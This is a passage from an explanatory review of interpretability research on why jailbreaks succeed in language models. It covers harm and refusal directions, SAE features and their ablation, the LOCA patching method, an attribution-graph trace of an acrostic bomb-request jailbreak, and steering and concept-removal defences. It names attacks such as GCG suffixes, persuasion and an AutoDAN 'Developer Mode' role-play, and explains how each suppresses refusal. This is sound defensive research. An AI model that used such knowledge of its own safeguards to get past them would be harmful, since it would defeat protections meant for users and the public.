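The results for PAIR fit the theory best. Its toxic concept contains the same warning words as that of plain harmful requests, and its jailbreak concept is about agreeing. The results for GCG fit only half the theory, because its toxic concept is equally clear but its jailbreak concept is unreadable. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list GCG among the attacks that make the model more inclined to comply. Neither concept is readable for Puzzler.

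Even the readable tokens are ambiguous, because the output matrix shows which words a direction makes more likely to come next. A direction that makes "caution" and "disclaimer" more likely could represent either danger in the request or the model's intention to write a warning. "Unfortunately" sounds more like the start of a refusal than a description of harm.

The token lists also don't show how strong a concept is, because v always has length one. This removes much of the apparent conflict with *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Suppose a model's harm score is 10 for a plain harmful request, 6 for the jailbroken version and 0 for a benign prompt. The jailbreak lowers the score by 4 compared with the plain request, but harm is still clearly present compared with the benign prompt. Neither comparison shows whether a score of 6 is enough to make the model refuse.

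Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that flags a prompt only if it contains both concepts. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed jailbreaks and false alarms, was 0.94 out of 1. So most jailbreaks do differ from benign prompts in the toxic direction. However, the benign prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and these differ from jailbreaks in many ways besides harm.

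### Separating harm from refusal

A harmful request normally gets a refusal and a harmless one normally doesn't, so a vector made from these two groups mixes harm with refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where the two come apart: harmful requests that a model accepted, and harmless ones that it refused because they sounded dangerous. They compared each activation h with the averages for two ordinary groups:

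s = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless requests)

The score s was calculated at the last token of the user's text and at the last template token before the reply. At the end of the user's text, harmful requests that the model accepted scored above zero and harmless requests that it refused scored below zero, so the score depended on whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the score depended on whether the model refused. All three models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, showed this reversal, although in Llama 2 it appeared only in later layers.

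Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means vector at each position. They call the vector from the end of the user's text the harmfulness direction and the one from the end of the template the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to a model's activations on harmless requests could make it refuse. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the two directions represent different concepts.

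The researchers therefore asked the model after each instruction whether the prompt could cause harm, so that the correct answer for a harmful request would be "Certainly" rather than "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

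The test is strong evidence about the harmfulness direction, because adding that direction made the models answer "Certainly", the opposite of how a refusal sounds. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. "No" is itself a refusing word, so adding the refusal direction could have made the request seem more harmful and also made "No" more likely, with the second effect hiding the first. The test shows that the two directions do different things, but the refusal direction may still carry some information about harm.

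Zhao and colleagues applied both measurements to three types of attack: GCG suffixes, templates with a slot for the harmful request, and persuasion, which rewrites the request with arguments for answering it. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, often without removing the harm. Some persuasive prompts pushed the harm score itself below zero. The clearest numbers come from using the harm score to classify prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. These are the shares it still classified as harmful:

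| Model | Suffix | Template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

By this measure, suffixes almost always override the refusal without hiding the harm, while persuasion hides the harm in 25% to 58% of successful cases. Templates hide the harm almost half the time in Qwen2 but never in the Llama models. These shares depend on using zero as the cut-off, and the researchers say the best value might be different.

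In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. Evidently a model can comply with a request that it still represents as harmful, even without a jailbreak in the prompt.

### Where the three accounts conflict

According to Zhao and colleagues, much of the earlier evidence that jailbreaks hide harm comes from reading the wrong token, at the end of the template. A jailbreak may resemble a harmless prompt there because the model is about to answer both. Zhao and colleagues list the 2024 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* among the studies that read this position.

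The criticism is plausible because that study's harmfulness vector comes from almost the same contrast as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, and adding that vector also makes models refuse. The reported loss of harmfulness could therefore be partly a loss of refusal. The researchers foresaw this problem and repeated the analysis with a harmfulness vector averaged over every token of the instruction. Harmfulness still fell, but by less in every model except MPT. The harm signal probably does weaken somewhat, though less than the main results suggest.

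The two studies' findings about suffixes could therefore both be true of the same attack. One found that GCG weakens a signal near the end of the prompt, and the other found that the harm remains detectable at the end of the user's text. Much of the remaining difference is about what to call the vector.

Zhao and colleagues conflict more directly with Zhang and colleagues, although both conclude that the concept of harm survives in many jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues find their toxic concept at the last token of the prompt, a position that Zhao and colleagues argue mostly holds refusal. If Zhao and colleagues are right, words such as "caution" and "unfortunately" could be traces of a refusal that the jailbreak has weakened but not removed. Extracting the toxic concept again at the end of the user's text would help test this.

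### Attacks with little in common

One way to test a proposed shared mechanism is to see whether it predicts the success of an unfamiliar attack. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then trained probes on the last token's activation, averaged over all layers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can also detect non-linear patterns.

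On methods in the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70% and often no better than guessing. The probes did better on Mistral, the one model without specific safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt.

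That conclusion conflicts with the common mechanism that *Understanding Jailbreak Success* proposes, but the measurements don't conflict. Subtracting a jailbreak vector tests whether restoring something the attack removed can stop it, whereas the probes had to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. If failed attacks also reduce refusal, but not enough, subtracting a vector could stop many kinds of attack even though a probe struggled to predict which would work. The size of the harmfulness drop also didn't predict success rates, which fits this explanation.

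The probes could also have failed on new methods because of how the data was balanced and labelled. Success rates varied between methods, from almost zero to over 90% in Mistral. The researchers balanced successes and failures, but unless they did so within each method, a probe could score well by recognising which method a prompt used, which wouldn't help with a new method. The automatic grader also counted vague and incoherent answers as failures, so a probe for refusal alone might transfer better. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes didn't capture.

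Their second result is evidence against explaining jailbreaks as a sum of directions. They used the probes to change activations and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Changes based on the non-linear probes raised and lowered compliance more than those based on the linear probes, at settings that largely preserved scores on a general-knowledge test. They conclude that the relevant features are partly non-linear, which would mean no single concept vector could represent them.

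However, the two methods also differ in how they change activations. The linear method adds the same vector to every activation, while the non-linear method adjusts each one in several steps until the probe's prediction has moved far enough. This tailoring could explain some of the non-linear method's advantage. The two kinds of probe differed only modestly in accuracy, so non-linear features may matter more for control than for prediction.

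Even a single kind of attack does more than lower refusal. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes that worked on other requests tended to move activations both against the refusal direction and perpendicular to it.

### What is in the refusal direction?

If many jailbreaks override the refusal, a description of the attack should also describe the refusal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split the refusal direction into smaller parts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for Qwen3-1.7B, but using factual questions that the model couldn't answer, where it either declined or made something up. Kazei did not test whether this direction is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests.

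Kazei trained a linear probe to tell upcoming refusals from made-up answers, then compared the probe's direction with the 32,768 features of an SAE, ranking the features in three ways. One ranking came from feeding the direction into the SAE, which has the problems Mayne and colleagues identified. The other two avoid those problems because one came from comparing the direction with each feature's vector and the other from measuring how much more active each feature was before refusals.

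The top features related to tone: hedging, official-sounding deference, politeness, first-person speech and apology. Another represented the word "As", which begins nearly all of these refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). This feature was active before every refusal, but also before 49% of the wrong answers.

Kazei then added the opener feature's vector to the last token's activation for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. This made a refusal opener the most likely next word in all 30 cases, but only about a third of the answers went on to refuse. The others began with "As of" and stated a supposed fact. Starting the reply with the opener, without changing any activations, produced refusals at about the same rate, so the direction seems to affect these answers mainly through the first word.

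The apology feature was active before 97% of refusals, yet the model didn't apologise in any of them. Adding the feature's vector at strengths that worked for the opener also produced no apologies. A feature can therefore be correctly listed as part of the refusal direction even if it hasn't been shown to help cause the refusal.

The opener feature also makes up little of the probe's direction. Its vector has a cosine of at most 0.25 with that direction, so it accounts for at most about 6% of the direction's squared length. The rest helps distinguish refusals from other answers but seems to matter less for producing refusals. The SAE came from the base model rather than the chat model and captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so another SAE could divide the direction differently.

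The first word may also matter in jailbreaks. The jailbreak concept that Zhang and colleagues found for PAIR favours "yes" and "sure", which often begin compliant answers. Such attacks could override the refusal partly by making a different opening word more likely. This is a guess from two unrelated experiments, but researchers could test it by adding the jailbreak concept while fixing the first word of the reply.

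Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for the SAE features that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B depend on to refuse harmful requests. They started with the features closest to the refusal direction at many layers, switched them off until the model complied, and then discarded those with little effect on the probability that the reply would begin with "I". Across 861 harmful requests, this left 2,538 different features for Gemma and 110 for Llama. Switching them off produced harmful answers to 33% of the requests in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features produced five harmful answers in Gemma and none in Llama.

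Some of the features had labels related to harm or violence, but most had labels about punctuation or programming. Prakash and colleagues suggest that these features may encode general grammar, or that the texts used for labelling were unsuitable. They also had three people judge which categories of harm a sample of the Llama features represented. In only 13.42% of cases, the judgements matched the categories of the prompts on which the features were active. The features clearly affect refusal, but we can't tell how from their labels.

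Many of the features, including 77 of Llama's 110, weren't active on the requests in question. Yet leaving these inactive features out of the intervention reduced the number of harmful answers from roughly 600 to 372. Prakash and colleagues conclude that some features act as backups, which become active only when others are switched off. A decomposition of the original activation would give such a feature a weight of zero, even though it could sustain the refusal during an attack.

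In Llama, however, most of the backups became active on the marker that opens every prompt. That marker comes before the request, and information flows only forwards, so a feature active there can't be responding to the request. Some of the effect may come from disturbing a token that all later tokens can attend to, rather than from backup harm detectors.

Prakash and colleagues also looked for features that matter in combination. They trained a factorisation machine, a model that adds a term for each pair of features to the usual weighted sum, to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts:

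ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here each x is the strength of one feature, and each c measures how much a pair of features contributes beyond their separate effects. In Llama, switching off the features selected this way, together with the earlier ones, produced harmful answers to 57% of the requests. Switching off the features with the largest weights in an ordinary linear probe did so for only 101 of the 861, or about 12%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the factorisation machine's features were chosen for their similarity to features already known to affect refusal. But it suggests, like the results of Kirch and colleagues, that weighting each feature separately misses some of what controls the answer.

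Kazei's single opener feature is compatible with the thousands of features found in Gemma. Kazei added a vector after the last layer, just before the model produced its first word, whereas Prakash and colleagues removed features from many earlier layers. One feature near the output can be enough to start a refusal, even if activating that feature normally takes many others.

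## Which concepts made one particular jailbreak work?

Most explanations of jailbreaks come from averages over many prompts, and an average may not describe any of them. Suppose one jailbreak lowers a model's harm score by 4 and doesn't change its refusal score, while another lowers the refusal score by 4 and doesn't change the harm score. On average, both scores fall by 2, but neither jailbreak has that effect. Averages could mislead even within one type of attack, since the persuasive rewordings that Zhao and colleagues tested hid the harm in only some of the successful cases. Probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on known types of attack often failed on unfamiliar types.

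Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA, for "local, causal", a method for explaining a single jailbreak prompt (a local explanation) rather than jailbreaks in general (a global one). It starts from a request that a model refused and a jailbreak that got the model to answer the same request. It then searches for a short list of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that make the model refuse again.

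### How LOCA builds an explanation

LOCA uses activation patching, which replaces part of the activations on one prompt with the matching part from another to see what changes. Activation patching normally needs two prompts with the same structure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", where only the landmark differs.

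A jailbreak can be hundreds of tokens longer than the plain request, so LOCA repeats the request's activations to make the lengths match. If the jailbreak is shorter, LOCA skips some of the request's activations. The chat template's tokens match one to one.

LOCA then compares the model's predictions for the first token of its reply. Let p_o be the probabilities after the original request, which usually favour a refusal opener such as "I", and p_j the probabilities after the jailbreak. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

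KL(p_o ‖ p_j) = Σ p_o(t) log [p_o(t) / p_j(t)]

The sum runs over every possible token t, and the result is zero when the predictions are identical.

Each candidate change affects one token's activation along one SAE feature's vector. For a long prompt and a large SAE, there can be tens of millions of candidates. Running the model once for each would take far too long, so LOCA estimates their effects:

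d(i, v) = [∇KL · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v]

Here h_j is the jailbreak's activation at token i, h_o is the matching activation from the original request, and v is the feature's vector. The first bracket uses the gradient of the KL divergence to give its slope as h_j moves along v. The second is the distance the patch would move h_j along v. If the slope is −0.5 and the distance is 2, the patch should reduce the divergence by 1. If the slope is −2 but the two prompts differ by only 0.1 along that feature, the expected reduction is 0.2.

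LOCA makes the patch with the most negative estimate:

new h_j = h_j + [(h_o − h_j) · v] v

This gives h_j the original request's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. LOCA then runs the model with the patch in place, recomputes all the estimates and chooses the next patch.

Recomputing the estimates helps because patches can have overlapping effects. Suppose patches A and B restore the same signal at neighbouring tokens, and either one alone would reduce the divergence by about 3, while patch C would reduce it by 1. A single ranking would put B second, even though B adds almost nothing once A is in place. With new estimates, C comes second. On Gemma 2, LOCA did better on every measure than a version that ranked the patches only once. It also beat a version that ranked them once and averaged the gradients over all tokens.

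The estimates assume that the divergence keeps changing at the same rate throughout a patch. Kumar and Ahuja checked this on 28,000 patches in Llama and found a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and actual changes. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested.

The values that LOCA restores are projection readouts, not the weights that the SAE's encoder would assign. Because features overlap, a feature could appear in an explanation even if the SAE gave it a weight of zero on both prompts. Its label, however, comes from texts on which the SAE gave it a high weight.

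### How many changes restore the refusal?

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. For each of four chat models, they kept the test pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. They patched one layer at a time, with at most 20 patches at that layer.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Where refusal generally returned | Average number of changes |
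|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 | from layer 36 of 62 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | layer 22 of 36 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | layer 10 of 26 | 12 |

The paper's main result of six changes therefore applies only to Llama. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes. The text reports tests on 140 of the Gemma 3 pairs, but a figure caption gives 50 jailbreaks for both Gemma 3 and Llama.

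Two earlier methods generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both look for SAE features that influence refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to this task. Both average gradients over tokens and rank the features only once. The comparison is good evidence for the two steps LOCA adds, but weaker evidence of how well the older methods do what they were designed for.

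"Refusal" in these results means only that the reply's first token matched that of the original refusal. In 10% of eligible Llama pairs and 5.5% of Gemma 2 pairs, the refused and jailbroken replies already began with the same word. For example, one jailbroken reply had numbered sections and began with the Roman numeral "I", which is also the first token of "I cannot". LOCA has almost nothing to correct in such a pair, but the pair still counts as a refusal.

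The researchers also had an automatic grader judge complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks. LOCA again stopped more of them than the other methods at every layer. However, the grader judged replies made with all 20 patches applied, so the result doesn't show that the first six or eight are enough for a full refusal.

### Where the changes fall

In Llama's layer 3, LOCA mostly selected tokens from the user's text, and it didn't clearly select words more often than punctuation. At layer 7 it selected a mixture of user text and template tokens. By layer 15 it selected mostly template tokens and some user tokens, and nearly all of them were punctuation. The results for Gemma 2 were similar.

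The shift towards punctuation is partly because Kumar and Ahuja counted every template token as punctuation, though they also found influential punctuation within the user's text. Zhao and colleagues had read harm and refusal only at the last tokens of the user's text and the template. In the LOCA results, earlier tokens matter too, at least in early layers, before attention has carried their information forward.

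### One jailbreak at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja interpret the explanation of one jailbreak in detail. The AutoDAN role-play prompt told Llama to act in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked about acquiring firearms illegally.

At layer 11, two changes restored the refusal. The first strengthened a feature at the template token "assistant", near the end of the prompt, where it is normally active after harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the user's text, weakened a feature that is normally active after requests to write code. The KL divergence was 0.77 after the first change and 0.04 after the second. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a signal associated with harmful requests and made this request resemble a harmless programming task.

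At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and their labels are much less helpful. It weakened a feature for generic text, one for newsletters and website cookies, and one for full stops in descriptions of chemical companies, which it weakened at two tokens. The fifth change strengthened a feature that is normally active after harmless questions, though we would expect weakening it to restore a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted that feature.

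Both lists describe the same jailbreak. The model may compute the two layer 11 features partly from the layer 3 features, but nothing in the layer 3 labels suggests this. The layer 11 explanation is more convincing partly because its labels happen to be readable.

Researchers also can't use a single case to test LOCA's premise that different jailbreaks work through different concepts. They would need to compare LOCA's lists for many jailbreaks. If the same few features kept appearing, a global explanation might be adequate.

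### What "minimal" and "causal" mean

LOCA's explanations are short but not guaranteed to be the shortest possible. Like matching pursuit, LOCA is greedy and keeps every patch, even if later patches make an earlier one unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching studies typically don't claim to have found the smallest set. Undoing each patch in turn would at least reveal the unnecessary ones.

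The word "causal" also needs care, because LOCA shows that certain changes cause the model to begin a refusal, but not that the opposite changes caused it to comply. Heimersheim and Nanda make a related distinction between activations sufficient to restore a behaviour and those necessary to maintain it.

Suppose a model refuses a request if it represents it as either dangerous or illegal, and a jailbreak succeeds by suppressing both concepts. Restoring either one brings back the refusal, so LOCA would stop after restoring one and leave the other out of its explanation, even though the jailbreak had to suppress both. Researchers could look for such omissions by patching in the other direction, from the jailbreak into the refused request, to see which changes make the model comply. Kumar and Ahuja report only patches that restore refusal.

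Another doubt is that LOCA worked about as well when the researchers matched the user's tokens at random. They found this counterintuitive and suspect that most tokens in a refused request carry similar information about safety. If so, LOCA may be inserting part of a refused request wherever that has the most effect, rather than undoing what the jailbreak did at a particular word. Patching in activations from an unrelated refused request would be a useful control. If those worked equally well, the explanation would be more about how the model refuses than about this jailbreak.

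*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that patching along a single direction can also change a model's output through a route the model wasn't using. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the jailbreak and the original prompt but doesn't affect the output. The second affects the output but is the same for both prompts. The jailbreak's activation is (0, 0) and the original's is (2, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) changes the jailbreak's activation to (1, 1). The second number, which was 0 for both prompts, is now 1, so the output changes. LOCA searches millions of candidates for those with a large expected effect, so it could easily select some that work this way.

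### Tracing a jailbreak through the reply

LOCA covers only the prompt and the first token of the reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a jailbreak further into the reply, using Anthropic's publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was a request for bomb-making instructions, with the word "bomb" hidden in the initials of an innocuous phrase. Claude decoded the word, gave a sentence of information and then declined to continue.

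The researchers trained a network similar to an SAE, with 30 million features, to reproduce the computations of many of Claude's layers. They used it to build attribution graphs, which show how much each feature contributed to other features and to a chosen output token. Error nodes in the graphs represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because the graphs describe this substitute network rather than Claude, the researchers tested their conclusions by changing features in Claude itself.

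When Claude started its reply, the graph showed no sign that Claude represented the hidden word, "bomb", as a whole. Separate groups of features each promoted some of its letters, and those letters came together only in the output. Even after writing the word, Claude didn't combine it with the request for instructions. The two features most relevant to harmful requests or refusal were only about 30% and 10% as strong as they are on a plain request.

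A few words later, Claude restated the task, and features for making a bomb rose to roughly 80% of the strength they had on the plain request. Claude still tended to finish its sentence, and it refused at the start of the next one. Both accounts of how jailbreaks work therefore apply to this prompt at different times. At first the prompt hid the harm, and later Claude represented it but kept going.

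To test the explanation, the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on the decoded word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. This activated features for harmful requests and could make Claude refuse immediately. Features for the word "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, at any strength they tried. A tenfold increase is a large intervention, but the difference in results suggests that the missing concept was specifically about making a bomb.

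The graphs don't explain why Claude failed to combine the two ideas sooner, because they take its attention patterns as given. The researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence and seemed to prompt the late refusal. Claude still mostly refused, in different words, when its attention was held fixed, but it kept complying when attention could respond to the change. Part of the mechanism evidently depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

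A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company presents as preliminary, shows that a comparison prompt can be misleading. The researchers had planned to compare the successful jailbreak with a similar prompt that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter, which Claude refused. They expected this prompt to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, but its graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. Claude also refused when they changed the spelled-out request to one about detecting a bomb, a harmless question that it answered when the wording was plain. Claude therefore refused the spelled-out prompt for a different reason than the plain request, but error nodes hid that reason.

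*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates the grouping and labeling of features in such graphs, which researchers otherwise have to do by hand. For each neuron in a graph, the system measures how much every input token contributed to it and how much it contributed to likely output tokens. It then groups neurons with similar results and has language models write and score the labels. On questions about state capitals, these labels predicted the input contributions about as well as human labels did (average correlation of 0.77 versus 0.78) and the output contributions better (0.81 versus 0.65). The system has some advantage in this comparison because it keeps the best-scoring of several labels.

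Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were responsible for a jailbreak producing harmful medical advice, and could use them to steer the model. Their groups combine results from a set of related prompts, so their explanation is less local than LOCA's.

### Asking a decoder about the activations

LOCA and attribution graphs both leave people with a list of features to interpret. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a second language model to read the list and answer questions about it. Their system has an encoder, which reads Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 15 and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token:

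a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

Here a is the activation. W_enc and b_enc turn it into one score per concept, TopK keeps 16 of those scores, and W_emb turns them back into a vector a′. The decoder, a lightly retrained copy of Llama, receives these vectors and a question in ordinary language.

Unlike an SAE, this encoder learns its concepts by helping the decoder predict text. During training, Llama processes a passage from the web, and the decoder learns to predict 16 tokens from the concepts active on the previous 16. Fine-tuning then teaches the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as their marital status. The encoder never receives the questions, so its concepts can't depend on them.

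For the jailbreak test, Huang and colleagues combined 50 harmful actions with three known templates and kept the prompts that worked. They gave the decoder Llama's activations on each prompt, but not on its reply, and asked it variants of "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" Another model judged whether the decoder's answer showed awareness of the harmful action.

The decoder's awareness rate was 50% on a template that places the request inside a dream, while every other method, including asking Llama directly, stayed below 30%. On a template that splits the harmful phrase into separate words, the 16-concept limit lost much of the information, and removing the limit more than tripled the awareness rate. A list of concepts short enough to read easily can therefore leave out the most important information about a jailbreak.

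These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried three phrasings of the question and kept the best one for each method and jailbreak. They also used only harmful actions, so the test doesn't measure how often the decoder would report harm in a harmless request. Awareness shows that the activations contain information about the harmful action, but not which change would have made Llama refuse, which is what LOCA is meant to find.

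The decoder's answers can also go beyond the evidence. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 50 plain harmful requests, which it refused, typically citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentioned legal or formal contexts, which the researchers count as independent support. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active for reasons unrelated to the law. The question is also leading, because it offers self-protection as one of two possible answers. A fairer test would be to check whether the same concept is active on harmless requests, then suppress it on the harmful ones to see whether the refusals change.

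## Does acting on the identified concepts stop the attack?

If researchers have correctly identified the concepts that made a jailbreak work, changing those concepts should stop it. Several groups have tested this by editing activations while a model processes an attack. These edits often reduce harmful answers, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Simpler defences sometimes work as well or better.

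### Why an edit tests more than a reconstruction

A good reconstruction is weak evidence for a set of weights, because other weights may fit equally well. In the earlier two-number example, one exact solution included deception and another didn't. Deleting deception could help distinguish them, because it might stop the attack if the first solution is right but would do nothing if the second is.

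Editing a direction also tests whether the model uses it. Reconstruction error weights all parts of an activation equally, including those that don't affect the answer. Assogba and colleagues compared 13 SAEs for Gemma 2 models and found no consistent relationship between how well an SAE reconstructed activations and how well steering with it worked.

An edit can stop an attack for reasons unrelated to the concept. Any large change to an activation might garble the answer, so researchers need to compare the edit with changes of the same size in random directions. An edit can also stop attacks by making the model refuse everything, so they need to test harmless prompts too. They should also test the edit on prompts, and preferably kinds of attack, that they didn't use to choose the concepts. LOCA, the method for explaining single jailbreaks, doesn't meet this last condition because it picks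 each change for its expected effect on the prompt it is explaining.

### Steering against GCG suffixes

The Feature Stories researchers chose concepts by how much GCG suffixes had shifted them, then tested whether pushing the activations back would reduce harm. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the concepts at a single layer about 80% of the way through each model and kept the top five. They added one concept vector at a time to the activation at the last input token:

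x′ = x + α‖x‖v

Here x is the activation, v is the concept vector scaled to length one, and α is the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. The researchers repeated this with three random directions per model and test set.

They graded the answers for harm, from 0 to 1, with StrongREJECT, the grader from the suffix experiment. These are the mean scores at strength 0.5, averaged over the five concepts or the three random directions. The last column is for the same random directions with their signs reversed.

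| Model | Test set | No steering | Concepts | Random | Random, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-8B | JailbreakBench | 0.474 | 0.105 | 0.411 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 0.371 | 0.192 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.107 |
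| Gemma 2 9B | JailbreakBench | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.111 |

On AdvBench, acting on the identified concepts reduced the harm score by 85% for Qwen, 41% for Llama and 10% for Gemma. Acting on random directions, without targeting any concept, reduced it by 28% for Qwen and 2% for Llama.

Random steering probably affects Llama more than the control suggests. A random direction has no meaningful sign, so its reverse is an equally good control. The reversed directions removed 23% of Llama's score. Averaged over both signs, random steering removed 26% of Qwen's score and about 13% of Llama's. Compared with these averages, the concepts look about three times as effective as random directions in both models. The control also used only three random vectors, which is a small sample.

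Random steering might reduce harm because GCG tunes a suffix so closely to the model that any disturbance can break the attack. The steering might also make the answers incoherent. Refusals and incoherent answers both get low harm scores, so these averages don't show which happened.

A strength of 0.5 is also more than is needed to undo the suffix. If a concept's cosine with the activation starts at zero, steering at this strength raises it to 0.45, whereas the suffixes shifted it by at most about 0.2. A strength of 0.25 raises the cosine to 0.24, which is closer to what the suffixes removed. At that strength, the concepts still reduced Qwen's score on AdvBench to 0.215, while random directions left it at 0.482. This is the most convincing comparison in the experiment because the concepts had a large effect while random directions had little. Llama's score fell only to 0.272 with the concepts,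 compared with 0.343 with random directions.

Steering Qwen away from the safety concepts at strength 0.5 gave a score of 0.549, slightly above its score without steering, while steering in random directions lowered the score. The effect of the concepts therefore depends on whether the steering is toward or away from them, as well as on its strength.

Gemma's answers contained little harm, and steering barely reduced it. Perhaps the shifts in Gemma's safety concepts didn't cause that harm, or perhaps steering at layer 34 of 42 was too late to reverse their effect.

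Scherbakov and colleagues chose the concepts for each test set using the same prompts they tested the steering on. This may not matter much for Qwen, since the same ten concepts topped the earlier rankings for both test sets. A more important limitation is that every attack was a GCG suffix, so the test doesn't show whether the concepts would also help against a role-play prompt.

The steering caused almost no refusals on harmless prompts. On 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, Llama and Gemma never refused for safety reasons at any strength, and Qwen refused 0.6% of the time at strength 0.5. These were ordinary instructions, and harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, would be a harder test.

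The experiment also lacks a control with concepts that the suffixes hardly shifted. Concept vectors come from differences between real activations, so they may influence a model more than random directions do, whatever their labels. If barely shifted concepts reduced harm equally well, the ranking wouldn't have identified anything specific to the attack.

### Removing concepts instead of adding them

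Steering adds a vector of a set length, whatever the activation contains. PaCE, the method with a dictionary of frequent words, instead uses the weights from a decomposition to decide how much of each concept to remove. GPT-4 first sorts the dictionary into benign and undesirable concepts. At each chosen layer, PaCE then edits the activation in three steps:

1. Decompose the activation into weighted concepts and a remainder.
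2. Set the weights of all undesirable concepts to zero.
3. Add the benign concepts and the remainder back together, and pass the result to the next layer.

Luo and colleagues tested PaCE in 2024 on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which are now several generations old. They used attacks from the SafeEdit dataset that had succeeded on the unedited models, and the dataset's own scorer rated the safety of each answer. For the smaller model, they added parts of the method one at a time:

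| Version of PaCE | Safety |
|---|---|
| Small dictionary of emotions, with concepts to remove chosen by hand | 50.2% |
| Dictionary of 10,000 concepts | 57.6% |
| Clustering of the concepts | 62.3% |
| Automatic sorting into benign and undesirable | 65.1% |
| Removal of the top 50 undesirable concepts | 76.5% |

The starting point of 50.2% therefore comes from an early version of PaCE, not the unedited model. The largest gain, 11.4 points, came from removing the top 50 concepts. The larger dictionary added 7.4 points.

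PaCE also had a higher safety score than all the simpler methods in all nine categories of harm for the larger model and in six for the smaller one. For attacks seeking physical harm, for example, the larger model's safety score was 13.6% without a defence, 47.4% when the researchers subtracted a fixed amount of a "harmful" vector, 51.4% when they projected that vector out, 78.0% when they told the model in the prompt to avoid undesirable concepts, and 99.3% with PaCE.

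The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the decomposition, because the two simpler edits removed one concept while PaCE removed 50. Luo and colleagues explain that removing many overlapping vectors without a decomposition would change the activation too much. Their main comparison also lacks a control that removes 50 randomly chosen benign concepts, which would show whether the choice of concepts matters.

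The researchers measured side effects by applying the same edits during MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. PaCE reduced accuracy from 43.4% to 37.1% in the smaller model and from 54.9% to 54.1% in the larger one. Subtracting the "harmful" vector caused a much larger drop in the smaller model, to 29.0%. With the prompt-based defence, the smaller model scored 15.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often refused or gave no clear answer.

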